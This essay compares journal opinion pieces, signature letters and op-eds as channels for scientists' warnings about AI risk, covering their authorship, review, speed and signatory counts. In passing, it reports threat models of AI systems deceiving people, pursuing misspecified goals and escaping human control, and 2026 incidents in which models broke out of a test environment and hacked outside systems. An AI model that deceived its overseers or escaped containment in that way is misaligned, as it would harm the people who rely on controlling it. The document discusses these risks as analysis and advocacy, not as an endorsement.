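# Journal opinion pieces, open letters and newspaper op-eds as channels for scientists' warnings about AI risk

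## The three channels and their best-known texts

Scientists who believe that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe have warned of it in print since at least 2014, mostly in scientific journal opinion pieces, open letters, and op-eds in newspapers and magazines. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, has used all three. He wrote an op-ed for the Independent in 2014 with Stephen Hawking and two other physicists, signed the best-known open letters of 2023, and co-wrote two articles in Science in 2024. The channels differ in who decides whether a text is published and who has to answer for it afterwards.

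Extreme AI risk means large-scale catastrophe from AI, up to and including an irreversible loss of human control and human extinction. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, describe one route to it. Companies are building systems that pursue goals on their own. The reward signal in training usually captures only part of what the developers intend, so a system may learn to pursue something else, and if it is good enough at hacking and persuasion, people may be unable to stop it. Bengio (2025), in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, adds two dangers that come from people, which are destructive acts by weak actors and the concentration of power among strong ones. Researchers disagree about how likely any of this is. Those who warn in public argue that waiting for certainty would be too dangerous. Bengio and colleagues write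 that societies took decades to confront climate change, whereas AI that outperforms people in many critical domains could arrive within this decade or the next, and that only an estimated 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concern safety. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, told Vincent, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

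### Who writes, who selects and who answers for the text

A journal opinion piece is a short article that argues for a view or a policy and reports no new research. Science publishes its policy pieces in a section called the Policy Forum, and the nearest equivalent in Nature is called Comment. Researchers write these pieces, often in groups that mix disciplines, and the journal's editors choose which to publish. The named authors are responsible for the argument, and the journal for selecting and editing it.

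Readers can easily mistake these articles for research findings because they appear in the same issues as research papers, with references and page numbers. Ruhl, Posner and Ricketts report in *Engaging policy in science writing* that the publisher of Science told contributors that in a Policy Forum "Opinion is acceptable but other views should be acknowledged". They read all 220 Policy Forums from 2011 to 2015 and checked each for a clear policy position, a named actor and a specific action. Just under 27 per cent had all three and just over 40 per cent took no position at all, so the section ranges from cautious analysis to demands on governments. In *Other submitted material*, a 2009 guide for contributors, Nature's editors described what they then called Commentary as "often provocative expert opinion pieces". A sister journal, Nature Reviews Bioengineering, uses nearly the same words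 for its Comments in *Content Types*, which sets a length of about 1,200 words and says the editors generally do not send Comments for peer review.

According to Ruhl and colleagues, Science sends many Policy Forums to outside reviewers. The Hebrew University of Jerusalem catalogues *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024), a three-page opinion piece in Science by Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, as a peer-reviewed article. That label may well be accurate, but a reviewer of an opinion piece can only check whether the facts are right and whether the authors treat other views fairly. Review cannot confirm that governments ought to forbid a class of AI systems, because that is a judgement about what to do. The word "consensus" also needs care. In *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, publicists at the University of Oxford called "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" (from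 here on, the 2024 Science paper) an "expert consensus paper". The consensus was among its 25 authors, who wrote in the abstract that researchers do not agree on how extreme risks arise or how to manage them.

A signature letter is a public text, from one sentence to several pages long, that gets its force from the people who sign it. An advocacy group or a few colleagues draft it, post it on a website and invite others to sign, so it reaches the public without going through an editor. The containment letter of October 2026 called for an international body to set and enforce standards for keeping AI systems contained. David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, says in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026) that he and others wrote it after talking with people in AI and computer security. Responsibility is more diffuse than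 in a journal. The drafters answer for the wording and the signatories for lending their names, though signatories do not all mean the same thing by signing.

The need for signatures also shapes the text. The Center for AI Safety cut its extinction statement of May 2023 to a single sentence of 22 words. It explained in the preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a succinct text might help. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that more than 350 people had signed at launch. Pacing the Frontier, a July 2026 statement by employees of AI companies, was kept to a few short paragraphs and does not spell out the worst outcomes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wanted stronger language, but thought in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) that the statement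 was about the best compromise available between saying more and winning more signatures.

Signature totals are hard to compare because organisers open their lists to different people. Anyone could sign the pause letter, in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked in March 2023 for a halt to training the most powerful systems. It had more than 1,100 names when Fortune (2023) covered it on 29 March, and the institute's page, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), later gave a count of 31,810. Only staff of frontier AI companies could sign Pacing the Frontier. It had 1,134 signatories on its first day, 267 of whom withheld their names from the public list, according to a copy the GitHub user akrolsmir saved that evening (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gives 1,324 five days later. Some lists are short by design. In September 2024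 three Turing Award winners and a dozen other scientists signed a letter on loss of control and malicious use, which Fortune (2024) reported, and a year later about 200 people backed a call for "red lines", according to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*. The web page of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), by contrast, leads with the logos of some forty organisations, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Few of them have any scientific standing on AI, so their backing is evidence of broad support rather than of expert opinion.

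An op-ed is an opinion article by an outside writer in a newspaper or magazine. An opinion editor selects it, and the writer is responsible for the argument and the outlet for the decision to publish it. Most op-eds are about as long as a Comment, though magazine essays can be several times longer. Writers don't need a scientific credential, and two of the most discussed AI warnings of spring 2023 came from people outside university science. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in Time, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, and has no degree. Ian Hogarth, who wrote in the Financial Times, is a technology investor. Scientists also write op-eds, sometimes to explain a letter they have signed. An AI researcher did this in Asia Times in October 2025 after signing a statement against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

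The lines between these channels are not always clear. An earlier version of the 2024 Science paper came out in October 2023, without a journal, and TIME covered it as an open letter. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for AI in a Substack essay, as SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) mentions. The essay reads like an op-ed, but no opinion editor had to accept it.

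### Texts from 2014 to 2026

| Date | Text | Channel | Authors or signatories | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2014 | Article in the Independent | Op-ed | Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark, Frank Wilczek | Serious research on the risks of AI that surpasses people |
| 22 March 2023 | Pause letter | Signature letter | More than 1,100 at launch, later 31,810 | That all AI labs "immediately pause for at least 6 months" training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model |
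| 29 March 2023 | "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down", Time | Op-ed | Eliezer Yudkowsky | An indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, by force if necessary |
| 13 April 2023 | "We must slow down the race to God-like AI", Financial Times | Op-ed (magazine essay) | Ian Hogarth | A slower race between companies, with government oversight of the most powerful systems |
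| 30 May 2023 | Extinction statement | Signature letter | More than 350 at launch | That reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" become "a global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war |
| 5 April 2024 | "Regulating advanced artificial agents", Science | Journal opinion piece | Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield, Stuart Russell | A ban on building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents |
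| 20 May 2024 | The 2024 Science paper | Journal opinion piece | Bengio, Hinton and 23 others | One-third of AI research budgets for safety and ethical use; licensing; proof of safety from developers |
| September 2024 | Letter on loss of control and malicious use | Signature letter | Three Turing Award winners and a dozen other scientists | Cooperation between governments on safeguards |
| September 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines | Signature letter | About 200 | International limits on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI by the end of 2026 |
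| 22 October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | Signature letter | 134,015 by the Future of Life Institute's later count | A "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until two conditions are met |
| March 2026 | Pro-Human AI Declaration | Signature letter | Some forty organisations on its page | That AI serve humanity and people stay in charge of it |
| 28 July 2026 | Pacing the Frontier | Signature letter | 1,134 on the first day, 1,324 by 2 August | US support for tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" |
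| 13 October 2026 | Containment letter | Signature letter | About 400 scientists from 34 countries | An international body for containment standards and a registry of security incidents |

The journal pieces make the most detailed demands. Besides the one-third share of research budgets, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Science, 2024) calls for regulators to give outside auditors deep access to frontier systems from the start of development. It also calls for developers to present safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system keeps risk within acceptable limits. It proposes rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches set levels of capability and relax if progress slows, so that people who disagree about timelines can support the same law. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* argues more narrowly that an AI that plans over long periods has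 an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, and that if it is capable enough, testing will probably not reveal this tendency. The paper concludes that developers should not be allowed to build such systems, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

A letter seldom has room for reasoning of that kind, so its meaning can depend heavily on single words. The superintelligence statement calls for a prohibition that would be lifted only with "broad scientific consensus" that development can proceed safely and controllably, and with "strong public buy-in". The researcher who defended it in Asia Times called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. Russell, who also supported it, said that it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures, as The Decoder reported. The op-ed's description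 is closer to the statement's plain wording, although Russell is right that the prohibition could be lifted. Pacing the Frontier avoids this problem by asking for less. It calls for governments to be able to slow AI research carried out by AI systems, but not for a slowdown now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, wrote that the roughly 1,200 signatories wanted this option available "if it ever becomes necessary".

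The harshest demand in the table comes from an op-ed, in which Yudkowsky wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. This is probably because a lone author doesn't risk losing co-signatories. A committee of 25 professors would have been very unlikely to agree to publish such a demand.

By 2026 the demands were also more closely tied to current events. The containment letter followed incidents in which AI models got out of poorly secured test environments and broke into outside systems. Reuters's *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that the signatories focus on models capable of cyberattacks. They want developers to isolate these models from external networks at first and open them to independent oversight. The signatories of the red-lines call set a deadline but left the list of bans open. The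 Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) lists AI command of nuclear arsenals and AI mass surveillance among the campaign's examples. Not all open letters warn of risk. Four days before Pacing the Frontier appeared, companies including Nvidia and Amazon published a letter defending freely downloadable models, and Willison counted 235 corporate signatories.

### Four yardsticks

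The simplest way to compare the channels is by audience, meaning the people who read a text or at least hear of it. For open letters, those who only hear of the text matter more than those who read it, since most people learn about letters through news reports. Audience size isn't enough for the comparison, because one legislator's adviser may matter more than a hundred thousand casual readers.

Perceived authority is how expert and trustworthy readers believe a source to be, whether or not they are right. Surveys and experiments can measure it, but they cannot show whether a warning is correct. Readers may give an opinion more weight than its argument deserves because of the name of the journal that published it.

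Speed is the time from deciding to write to publication. It matters more for AI than for most subjects because AI systems change so fast. The 2024 Science paper appeared in the journal seven months after its first public version.

The last criterion is how open a text is to the charge of hype, meaning that its warning goes beyond the evidence or serves the interests of those who make it. Critics including the linguist Emily Bender made that charge against the extinction statement on the day it came out. Its drafters had made it easy to sign by leaving out the evidence, and had put the heads of leading AI companies at the top of the list of signatories. Brevity and famous names also made the statement easy to report, so the features that help a letter meet one criterion can cause it to fall short on another.

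## From draft to publication: who checks the text and how long it takes

Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors posted their 2024 Science paper online as a preprint, before journal review, and later published it in the journal. The argument and most of the demands stayed the same, so comparing the two versions shows fairly well what a journal adds to a warning and how long that takes.

### One text, two publications

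The preprint came out on 24 October 2023, according to *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research group at Berkeley. No editor had to accept it, so the authors could choose the date, and they chose one a week before the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023) is dated 26 October on arXiv, the server where most AI researchers post preprints. A website also has no page limit, so the authors could attach a policy supplement. According to BetaKit's *Hinton, Bengio, among 24 expert signatories with policy-focused AI recommendations* (2023), they used it to ask for whistleblower protections, a registry of AI systems, and powers for regulators to audit and pause development.

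Several reporters mistook the preprint for an open letter. Mukherjee (2023), in *Nobel laureate among group of top scientists to pen letter*, a Reuters story, called it a letter throughout and referred to its authors as signatories, as did BetaKit. TIME made the same mistake and corrected it within the day ("It is a paper, not an open letter."), though the corrected article still calls Russell "a co-author of the letter". The confusion is understandable, since the document had famous names, a list of demands and a summit to address, and no journal's name on it. But the 24 authors had to agree on several pages of argument, whereas someone who signs a letter usually receives a finished text and can only accept or decline it. Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley roboticist who had not signed the earlier letters, told TIME that the cautiously optimistic tone of this text was a better fit.

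Science published the revised version on 20 May 2024, 209 days after the preprint and a day before the second summit opened in Seoul. At a journal, an editor usually decides whether to take a submission further, may send it to outside reviewers, and returns it to the authors with changes to make. The journal then edits it to fit the available space. The published version filled four pages of the 24 May issue, according to the Hebrew University's catalogue entry for Bengio and colleagues. Journals also commonly set an embargo, which lets reporters read an article early if they hold their stories until a fixed time.

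The publicity was ready before publication, whether or not Science used an embargo. The University of Oxford's press release, issued the same day as the article, quoted eight co-authors. Science put the article online four days before the printed issue, which suggests that somebody wanted it out before the summit. Vector Institute's *World-leading AI Trust and Safety Experts Publish Major Paper* (2024), a notice from the Toronto institute where five co-authors work, also mentioned that the article's release coincided with the summit.

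The 209 days run from first release to journal publication, and it is hard to tell how much of that time Science itself took. Oxford's repository record for Bengio and colleagues gives an acceptance date of 9 September 2023, which is almost certainly wrong because the authors were still looking up sources for the preprint on 16 October. Some of the interval probably went on rewriting and some, perhaps, on waiting for the Seoul summit, so Science may have needed much less than 209 days.

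### What changed between October and May

*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) covered AI risk in general. The researchers later gave it a new title that narrowed the subject to extreme risk, and reworked both the claims and the demands.

| | Preprint, 2023 | Science, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" | "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" |
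| Authors | 24 | 25, with Trevor Darrell of Berkeley added |
| Disagreement among researchers | Not mentioned in the abstract | Abstract grants that researchers disagree on how extreme risks arise and how to manage them |
| Loss of control | Advanced autonomous systems "will pose unprecedented control challenges" | AI "may soon pose" such challenges |
| Spending on safety | "Far less" than on making AI more powerful | An estimated 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concern safety |
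| Outside access to AI systems | For regulators, before deployment | For outside auditors, from the start of development |
| Proof of safety | Companies show that their plans keep risk acceptable | Companies present safety cases |
| Response to new capabilities | Standards that depend on capability, plus if-then commitments by companies | Government rules that tighten automatically and relax if progress slows |
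| Share of AI research budgets for safety and ethical use | At least one-third | At least one-third |

The change from "will pose" to "may soon pose", the later wording in the University of Oxford's summary, is smaller than it looks, because "may" is less certain than "will" but "soon" brings the danger closer. The authors also removed deception from the list of dangerous skills in which AI was making progress, which still included hacking, social manipulation and strategic planning. They did not change the forecast that AI could outperform people within this decade or the next.

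The demands mostly became more exact between the preprint and the version in Science. In the preprint, companies had to show that their plans kept risk "below an acceptable level", but the form of the evidence was left open. The Science version specifies a safety case, which engineers already use in aviation. It also replaces a general request for standards that depend on capability with rules that tighten when AI reaches a named capability, which are easier to turn into law. Ruhl and colleagues suggest that some journal editors and reviewers may be wary of articles that look like advocacy, but any such wariness at Science had little visible effect on the text. The strictest passage, on what governments must be ready to do about exceptionally capable systems, was kept almost word for word. It includes licensing their development, halting it if worrying capabilities appear, and requiring security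 that can withstand hackers working for a state.

None of this proves that reviewers improved the text, because the authors might have made many of the same changes on their own. They had seven months to read criticism of the preprint, and the political situation also changed in that time. By May 2024 governments had met at Bletchley Park, and the United States had an AI Safety Institute with an annual budget of 10 million dollars, which the University of Oxford compared with the Food and Drug Administration's 6.7 billion.

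A journal's editing does not cover the publicity around an article. The preprint said that unchecked AI advancement "could culminate" in mass loss of life and even human extinction. Newsrooms were sent the Oxford press release, which made the stronger claim that there was "a very real chance" of this.

### How organisers launch a letter

A signature letter needs no editor's approval, but its organisers have to find signatories before launching it, because reporters notice a letter mainly for the names on it. In *Why They're Worried*, an MIT student paper, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) followed up with 37 early signatories of the pause letter. They report that the Future of Life Institute personally approached hundreds of leading researchers and people in industry "weeks before" publication. These first signatories had no say in the wording, and one reported not having read the whole letter,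 so even hundreds of expert signatories do not serve as reviewers.

The final wording of the pause letter probably went from draft to headlines in about two weeks, though the institute may have begun sounding people out earlier. OpenAI released GPT-4, which the letter used as its upper limit, on 14 March 2023. The letter is dated 22 March, which Struckman and Kupiec give as the day of publication, but the press did not pick it up until 29 March. Two weeks is very fast for a text with more than a thousand names, and it was possible only because no signatory had to agree to changes.

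Other organisers have spent longer on drafting. The consultation David Lie described for the containment letter is closer to how co-authors work. Pacing the Frontier must also have had a private stage of some length, since more than 1,100 employees of competing companies are unlikely to have found the statement independently on the morning of its release.

### Checking the names

In its first days, the pause letter carried fake signatures because anyone could fill in the online form. The published list included Xi Jinping, China's president, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who said publicly that he had not signed and disagreed with the letter's premise. The institute stopped displaying new names until its staff caught up on checking them, and told readers that it had directly verified the names near the top of the list.

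The letter's signature count still looks unsettled. Struckman and Kupiec wrote in the spring of 2023 that it had gained over 50,000 signatures in less than two months, but the institute later listed 31,810 on its page. The most likely explanation is that the higher figure included names that nobody had checked yet. If so, more than a third of those signatures never reached the published total, either because they failed the checks or for some other reason.

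A few false names among tens of thousands do not change what a letter shows about public support, but a false name at the top does, because readers and reporters judge the letter by its most prominent signatories. The institute was right to check those signatories first, but it should have done so before launch. LeCun was one of the best-known opponents of the letter's view, so wrongly listing him as a signatory gave critics an easy objection in the week when most people first heard of the letter.

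Later organisers reduced the problem by narrowing who could sign. Only employees of frontier AI companies could join Pacing the Frontier, and the containment letter had about 400 signatories, few enough for a patient reader to look up. But almost a quarter of those who signed Pacing the Frontier on its first day withheld their names, and for these signatures readers have only the organisers' word. The employees had good reason to stay anonymous, since they were commenting on their own employers' business. Neither Nolan on Pacing the Frontier nor Nichols on the containment letter explains how the organisers confirmed who had signed, although both headlines include the number of signatories.

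Journals rarely have this difficulty, because their editors correspond with the authors and normally require every author to approve the final version. An opinion editor deals with one or two writers and can telephone them. Scientific American's *Submission Instructions* rule out ghostwritten pieces, explaining that its editors expect to work directly with the writer. Others may pitch on the writer's behalf, so a university press office can still start the process.

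### Pitching an op-ed

SAPIENS's *How to Pitch*, a guide from an anthropology magazine, explains that scholars send a journal a complete draft, while magazine and newspaper writers begin with a pitch, a short proposal that lets a busy editor decide quickly. Scientific American, however, wants the draft and the pitch together. The pitch has to give the main argument and explain why it is relevant to science or science's role in society. The magazine's editors reply only if they decide to commission the piece.

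Outlets differ greatly in how they check drafts. Scientific American tells contributors that "nothing is published as submitted". According to Foreign Affairs' *Manuscript Submissions*, the magazine has no fact checkers and relies on authors to get their facts right. Writers there should be able to supply a citation for any fact or quotation, but the magazine tries to avoid footnotes, so readers do not see most of the sources. No journal had reviewed the 2023 preprint, but it listed some sixty references, so readers could check its claims more easily than those in a well-edited magazine essay.

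A single author with a willing editor can publish an op-ed while people are still talking about the event it responds to. Yudkowsky's article in Time, which answered the pause letter by demanding far more than a pause, appeared on 29 March 2023, seven days after the date on the letter and on the same day as much of the first news coverage. The letter had already been circulating among possible signatories, so he may have had more than a week to prepare. A researcher's defence of the superintelligence statement appeared in Asia Times no more than nine days after the statement's release on 22 October 2025.

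These two cases make the channel look faster than it often is, because both writers had found an outlet that wanted the piece. Opinion pages usually insist on exclusive use, so a writer rejected by one editor has to start again elsewhere, and by then the occasion may have passed. Foreign Affairs considers manuscripts on a rolling basis, without a fixed editorial calendar, which helps a writer with a timely subject but doesn't guarantee a publication date.

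### Two letters after a breach

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Scientists and AI company staff issued two signed letters in the following months. The first, Pacing the Frontier, was released on 28 July. Nolan places it "in the wake of" the breach but does not date the disclosure, so the exact interval is unclear. The containment letter followed on 13 October, 77 days after the first letter and more than 77 days after the disclosure.

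The breach probably influenced Pacing the Frontier less than the timing suggests. The statement is about AI systems that do AI research. Nolan reports that Anthropic had argued in June that the world lacked the tools to pace that kind of acceleration deliberately, and the signatories used very similar words in July. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, told Nolan that many people in the companies felt "a general sense of uneasiness" with several causes. It seems that the idea was already circulating and that the breach made people more willing to sign the statement and the press more willing to report it.

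The connection is much closer for the containment letter, since its signatories asked for standards against the kind of failure that had occurred. The eleven weeks between the two letters also gave the drafters more evidence. Nichols describes the Hugging Face breach as the first in a growing number of similar disclosures, so by October the scientists could point to a pattern, whereas in July they would have had little more than one company's accident. Reuters, in *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, adds that six companies had signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures about a month earlier. This gave the scientists a current example to argue against when they said that voluntary commitments were not enough.

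Because of the wait, the letter appeared after Canada's AI minister had suggested a similar international board, as Nichols notes. It therefore supported an idea already in public discussion, which may have made it more useful to governments and less interesting to newspapers.

### What the time buys

The intervals below have different starting points, so they show the order of magnitude for each channel and little more.

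| Text | Channel | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky in Time | Op-ed | 7 days after the date on the pause letter |
| Defence of the superintelligence statement in Asia Times | Op-ed | At most 9 days after the statement's release |
| Pause letter | Signature letter | About two weeks from GPT-4's release to the first wide news coverage, with some recruitment possibly earlier |
| Containment letter | Signature letter | More than 77 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach |
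| The 2024 Science paper | Journal opinion piece | 209 days after the preprint |

The time each channel takes overlaps more with the others than their reputations suggest. An open letter can take months if its drafters consult widely, and a journal could in principle publish an urgent opinion piece within weeks. The organisers of the pause letter saved time by skipping consultation and, at first, proper checks on signatories' names.

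How much a delay matters depends on the text's subject. If a group of scientists had begun an article on the Hugging Face breach the day Pacing the Frontier came out, and it had taken as long as the Science paper did after its preprint, it would have appeared on 22 February 2027. By October 2026 there had been further breaches and a voluntary accord, so the article would have needed rewriting at least once before publication. Policy was changing just as fast. In the two months before Pacing the Frontier, as Nolan recounts, US restrictions led Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay the full release of another. Detailed advice on such restrictions submitted in May would have been out of date by July.

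Waiting did much less harm to the 2024 Science paper, because its argument did not depend on a particular model or incident. Its recommendations were already familiar when the preprint came out in October 2023, and another seven months before journal publication did little to date them. TIME observed that October that they closely matched the policies most popular in a survey of experts in May. The preprint also put the recommendations before governments ahead of the Bletchley Park summit, and the journal version followed in time for the Seoul summit.

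A drawback of early release is that the public sees the less careful version first. In October 2023, reporters had a text with the claim that AI "will pose" unprecedented problems of control, and its abstract did not mention disagreement among researchers. The better-hedged version came out when the argument was no longer news. Scientists who plan to release a preprint therefore have a reason to settle the hedging beforehand and use the months before journal publication to work on the detail of their proposals, where the Bengio and Hinton text improved most.

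The authors could have had most of the preprint's checking done without a journal. Colleagues can read a draft critically in a week, and a letter's organisers can write to each prominent signatory before launch. But the authors could not themselves arrange for editors with no stake in the campaign to decide that the argument deserved four pages of Science. Library catalogues now list the article as peer reviewed, a label the preprint could not have had.

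## What a signature or a byline vouches for

People who put their names to a journal opinion piece or an op-ed generally believe all of it, but people who sign an open letter often don't. The best evidence for this comes from people who signed the pause letter and then explained why they had signed.

### What a name commits its owner to

A co-author of a journal opinion piece takes responsibility for the whole argument, including its evidence, proposals and admissions of doubt. The 2024 Science paper has 25 authors, and a reporter can fairly ask any of them why safety and ethical use should get a third of AI research budgets and not a tenth. "I only agreed with the general idea" would be a poor answer. Co-authors do divide the work, so a lawyer may rely on the computer scientists for the technical passages. But they normally all have the chance to object before publication, and anyone who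 still disagrees can withdraw.

A joint text may still be milder than some of its authors' own opinions. Bengio and Russell called in Science for a ban on some long-term planning agents, and about six weeks later they asked for licensing in the 2024 Science paper. They could have wanted both, but licensing was probably easier for 25 people to agree on.

An op-ed writer is responsible for every sentence except the headline, which an editor usually writes. Yudkowsky had no co-author, so anyone who objected to his remark about destroying data centres could hold him alone responsible for it.

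Signing a letter is a weaker commitment than putting a byline on an article, because signatories can't endorse only the parts they agree with. A signature usually means that the person agrees with the letter's general direction and thinks the letter will do more good than harm.

### Why people signed the pause letter

In the spring of 2023, Struckman and Kupiec asked early signatories of the pause letter what they believed. They sent 143 emails to the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and to nearly every early signatory from MIT. They requested half-hour interviews and offered two short online forms to people with less time. They received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 signatories. The interviewees came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives. All of them read and approved the paper's account of their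 views.

Almost none of the signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not believe anyone who signed expected one. A large majority did not share the apocalyptic outlook of parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Benjamin Rosman, who teaches computer science at the University of the Witwatersrand, said that a signatory weighs up the text, and that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

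They all thought that AI development was moving too fast, but their specific worries varied widely. Vardi expected more and better phishing emails. Phillip Isola of MIT was most worried that countries would adapt the models for war, and Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, feared political propaganda. Only a few shared the letter's focus on existential risk, including James Koppel, who had researched programming tools.

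The signatories also wanted to reach different people. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to alert regulators because he thought change would come from them, not from a thousand signatures. Baeza-Yates saw that the prominent signatories gave the letter a chance of public impact. If some people sign because of who else has signed, a thousand signatures are weaker evidence than a thousand independent judgements.

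Struckman and Kupiec admit to an "exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias". They heard only from people who had signed, so they could not learn why others refused. About three-quarters of their emails produced no contribution, and signatories with mixed feelings may have been more eager to explain themselves than those who fully agreed. The paper was also coursework and was not peer reviewed. Little can therefore be inferred from its proportions about the tens of thousands who signed later. But a few clear cases, such as Vardi's, are enough to show that signing a letter doesn't always mean endorsing all of it. A headline saying that a thousand experts want a pause would match the letter's text but misstate the views of many who signed it.

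### Common knowledge and the length of a text

The extinction statement avoids most of these disagreements because its single sentence contains no probability, date or remedy. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of a 99 per cent chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. A researcher who puts the chance at 1 per cent could honestly sign the same sentence as Yampolskiy.

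Such a thin text can still be useful if the aim is to create common knowledge. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Two researchers in one department might both worry about extinction, but each suspects the other would find the idea ridiculous, so neither mentions it, and each takes the other's silence as confirmation. If each then sees the other's name on a public list, and knows that their colleagues have seen it too, the subject becomes much easier to raise, even though neither has learned anything new about AI.

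The statement's preamble described it as difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a public list of names is a sensible remedy. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed Pacing the Frontier and wrote in a comment on its website that it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". For this purpose, it matters more that readers recognise the names than that the signatories agree on details.

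Signing the pause letter meant agreeing to much more. Its signatories endorsed the claim that AI labs were in an "out-of-control race" and the principle that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. They also called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Each addition gave a sympathetic reader another reason not to sign, or to sign with reservations.

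If a letter makes ten claims and a typical sympathiser has a 90 per cent chance of accepting each one, regardless of the others, the chance of accepting all ten is about 35 per cent. With two claims, it is 81 per cent. In practice the chances are not independent, because Field found that beliefs about AI risk come in clusters. People who think AI can always be switched off, for example, also tend to think the dangers are overstated. More than 35 per cent of sympathisers would therefore probably accept all ten claims, but the longer letter would still lose more people than the shorter one.

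The pause letter gave its readers something to act on. Companies could comply or refuse, and six months later anyone could check whether they had paused. It would be harder to tell whether a government had followed the extinction statement, since almost any spending on AI safety could count as treating the risk of extinction as a priority. A minister who read the statement would learn that hundreds of experts took the risk seriously, but would still have to ask them what to do.

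### The careful wording of Pacing the Frontier

Pacing the Frontier seeks a position between these two. It asks only for tools to slow automated AI research, not for a slowdown now, and it heavily qualifies its reasons. It says that the leading companies believe they "could be close" to automating AI research, that the effect on the speed of progress is hard to predict, and that society "may need the option to buy time".

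Nolan called the language "notably careful and slightly vague", possibly because US policy was unsettled. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told her that "they don't want a pause". That may be true of most of them, but one signatory, the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao, wrote in a comment on the statement's website that the world was in a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and had to coordinate to slow down to survive. Laura Weidinger of Google, who signed the same few paragraphs, began her comment with a condition, "If it's true that AI will be as transformational as electricity", and asked for governance, safety and attention to the public interest.

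These comments supply some of what a signature leaves out. The website had 76 of them on 29 July, when the statement had 1,171 signatories, so about one signatory in fifteen had publicly explained a personal view. Signatories write in their own names, not for their employers, so a comment is closer to a very short op-ed than to a signature. Other organisers could easily copy the idea. With a few dozen such comments, readers of the pause letter would have learned on the first day much of what Struckman and Kupiec had to find out by email.

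Careful wording protects signatories only if reporters keep to it. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026) correctly reported that the statement did not call for an immediate pause. But the Moroccan news site also listed support for AI safety research among the statement's recommendations, along with policies for managing increasingly powerful systems. These additions are harmless, and most signatories would probably agree with them, but neither was in the statement that the 1,273 people signed.

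### Signatures without a denominator

Le360 counted 1,273 verified signatories on 30 July 2026 and named ten of their employers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. To judge what share of the industry that is, a reader also needs to know how many people could have signed, which depends on who counts as an employee of a frontier AI company. Microsoft and Amazon employ vast numbers of people who have nothing to do with building AI models, and including them would make the share tiny.

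A newspaper headline about 1,273 signatures would be hard to interpret without knowing how many people were eligible to sign. To take two invented totals, the signatures would be about 25 per cent of 5,000 eligible people, but only about 6 per cent of 20,000. The higher share would be remarkable in an industry where signing could annoy an employer.

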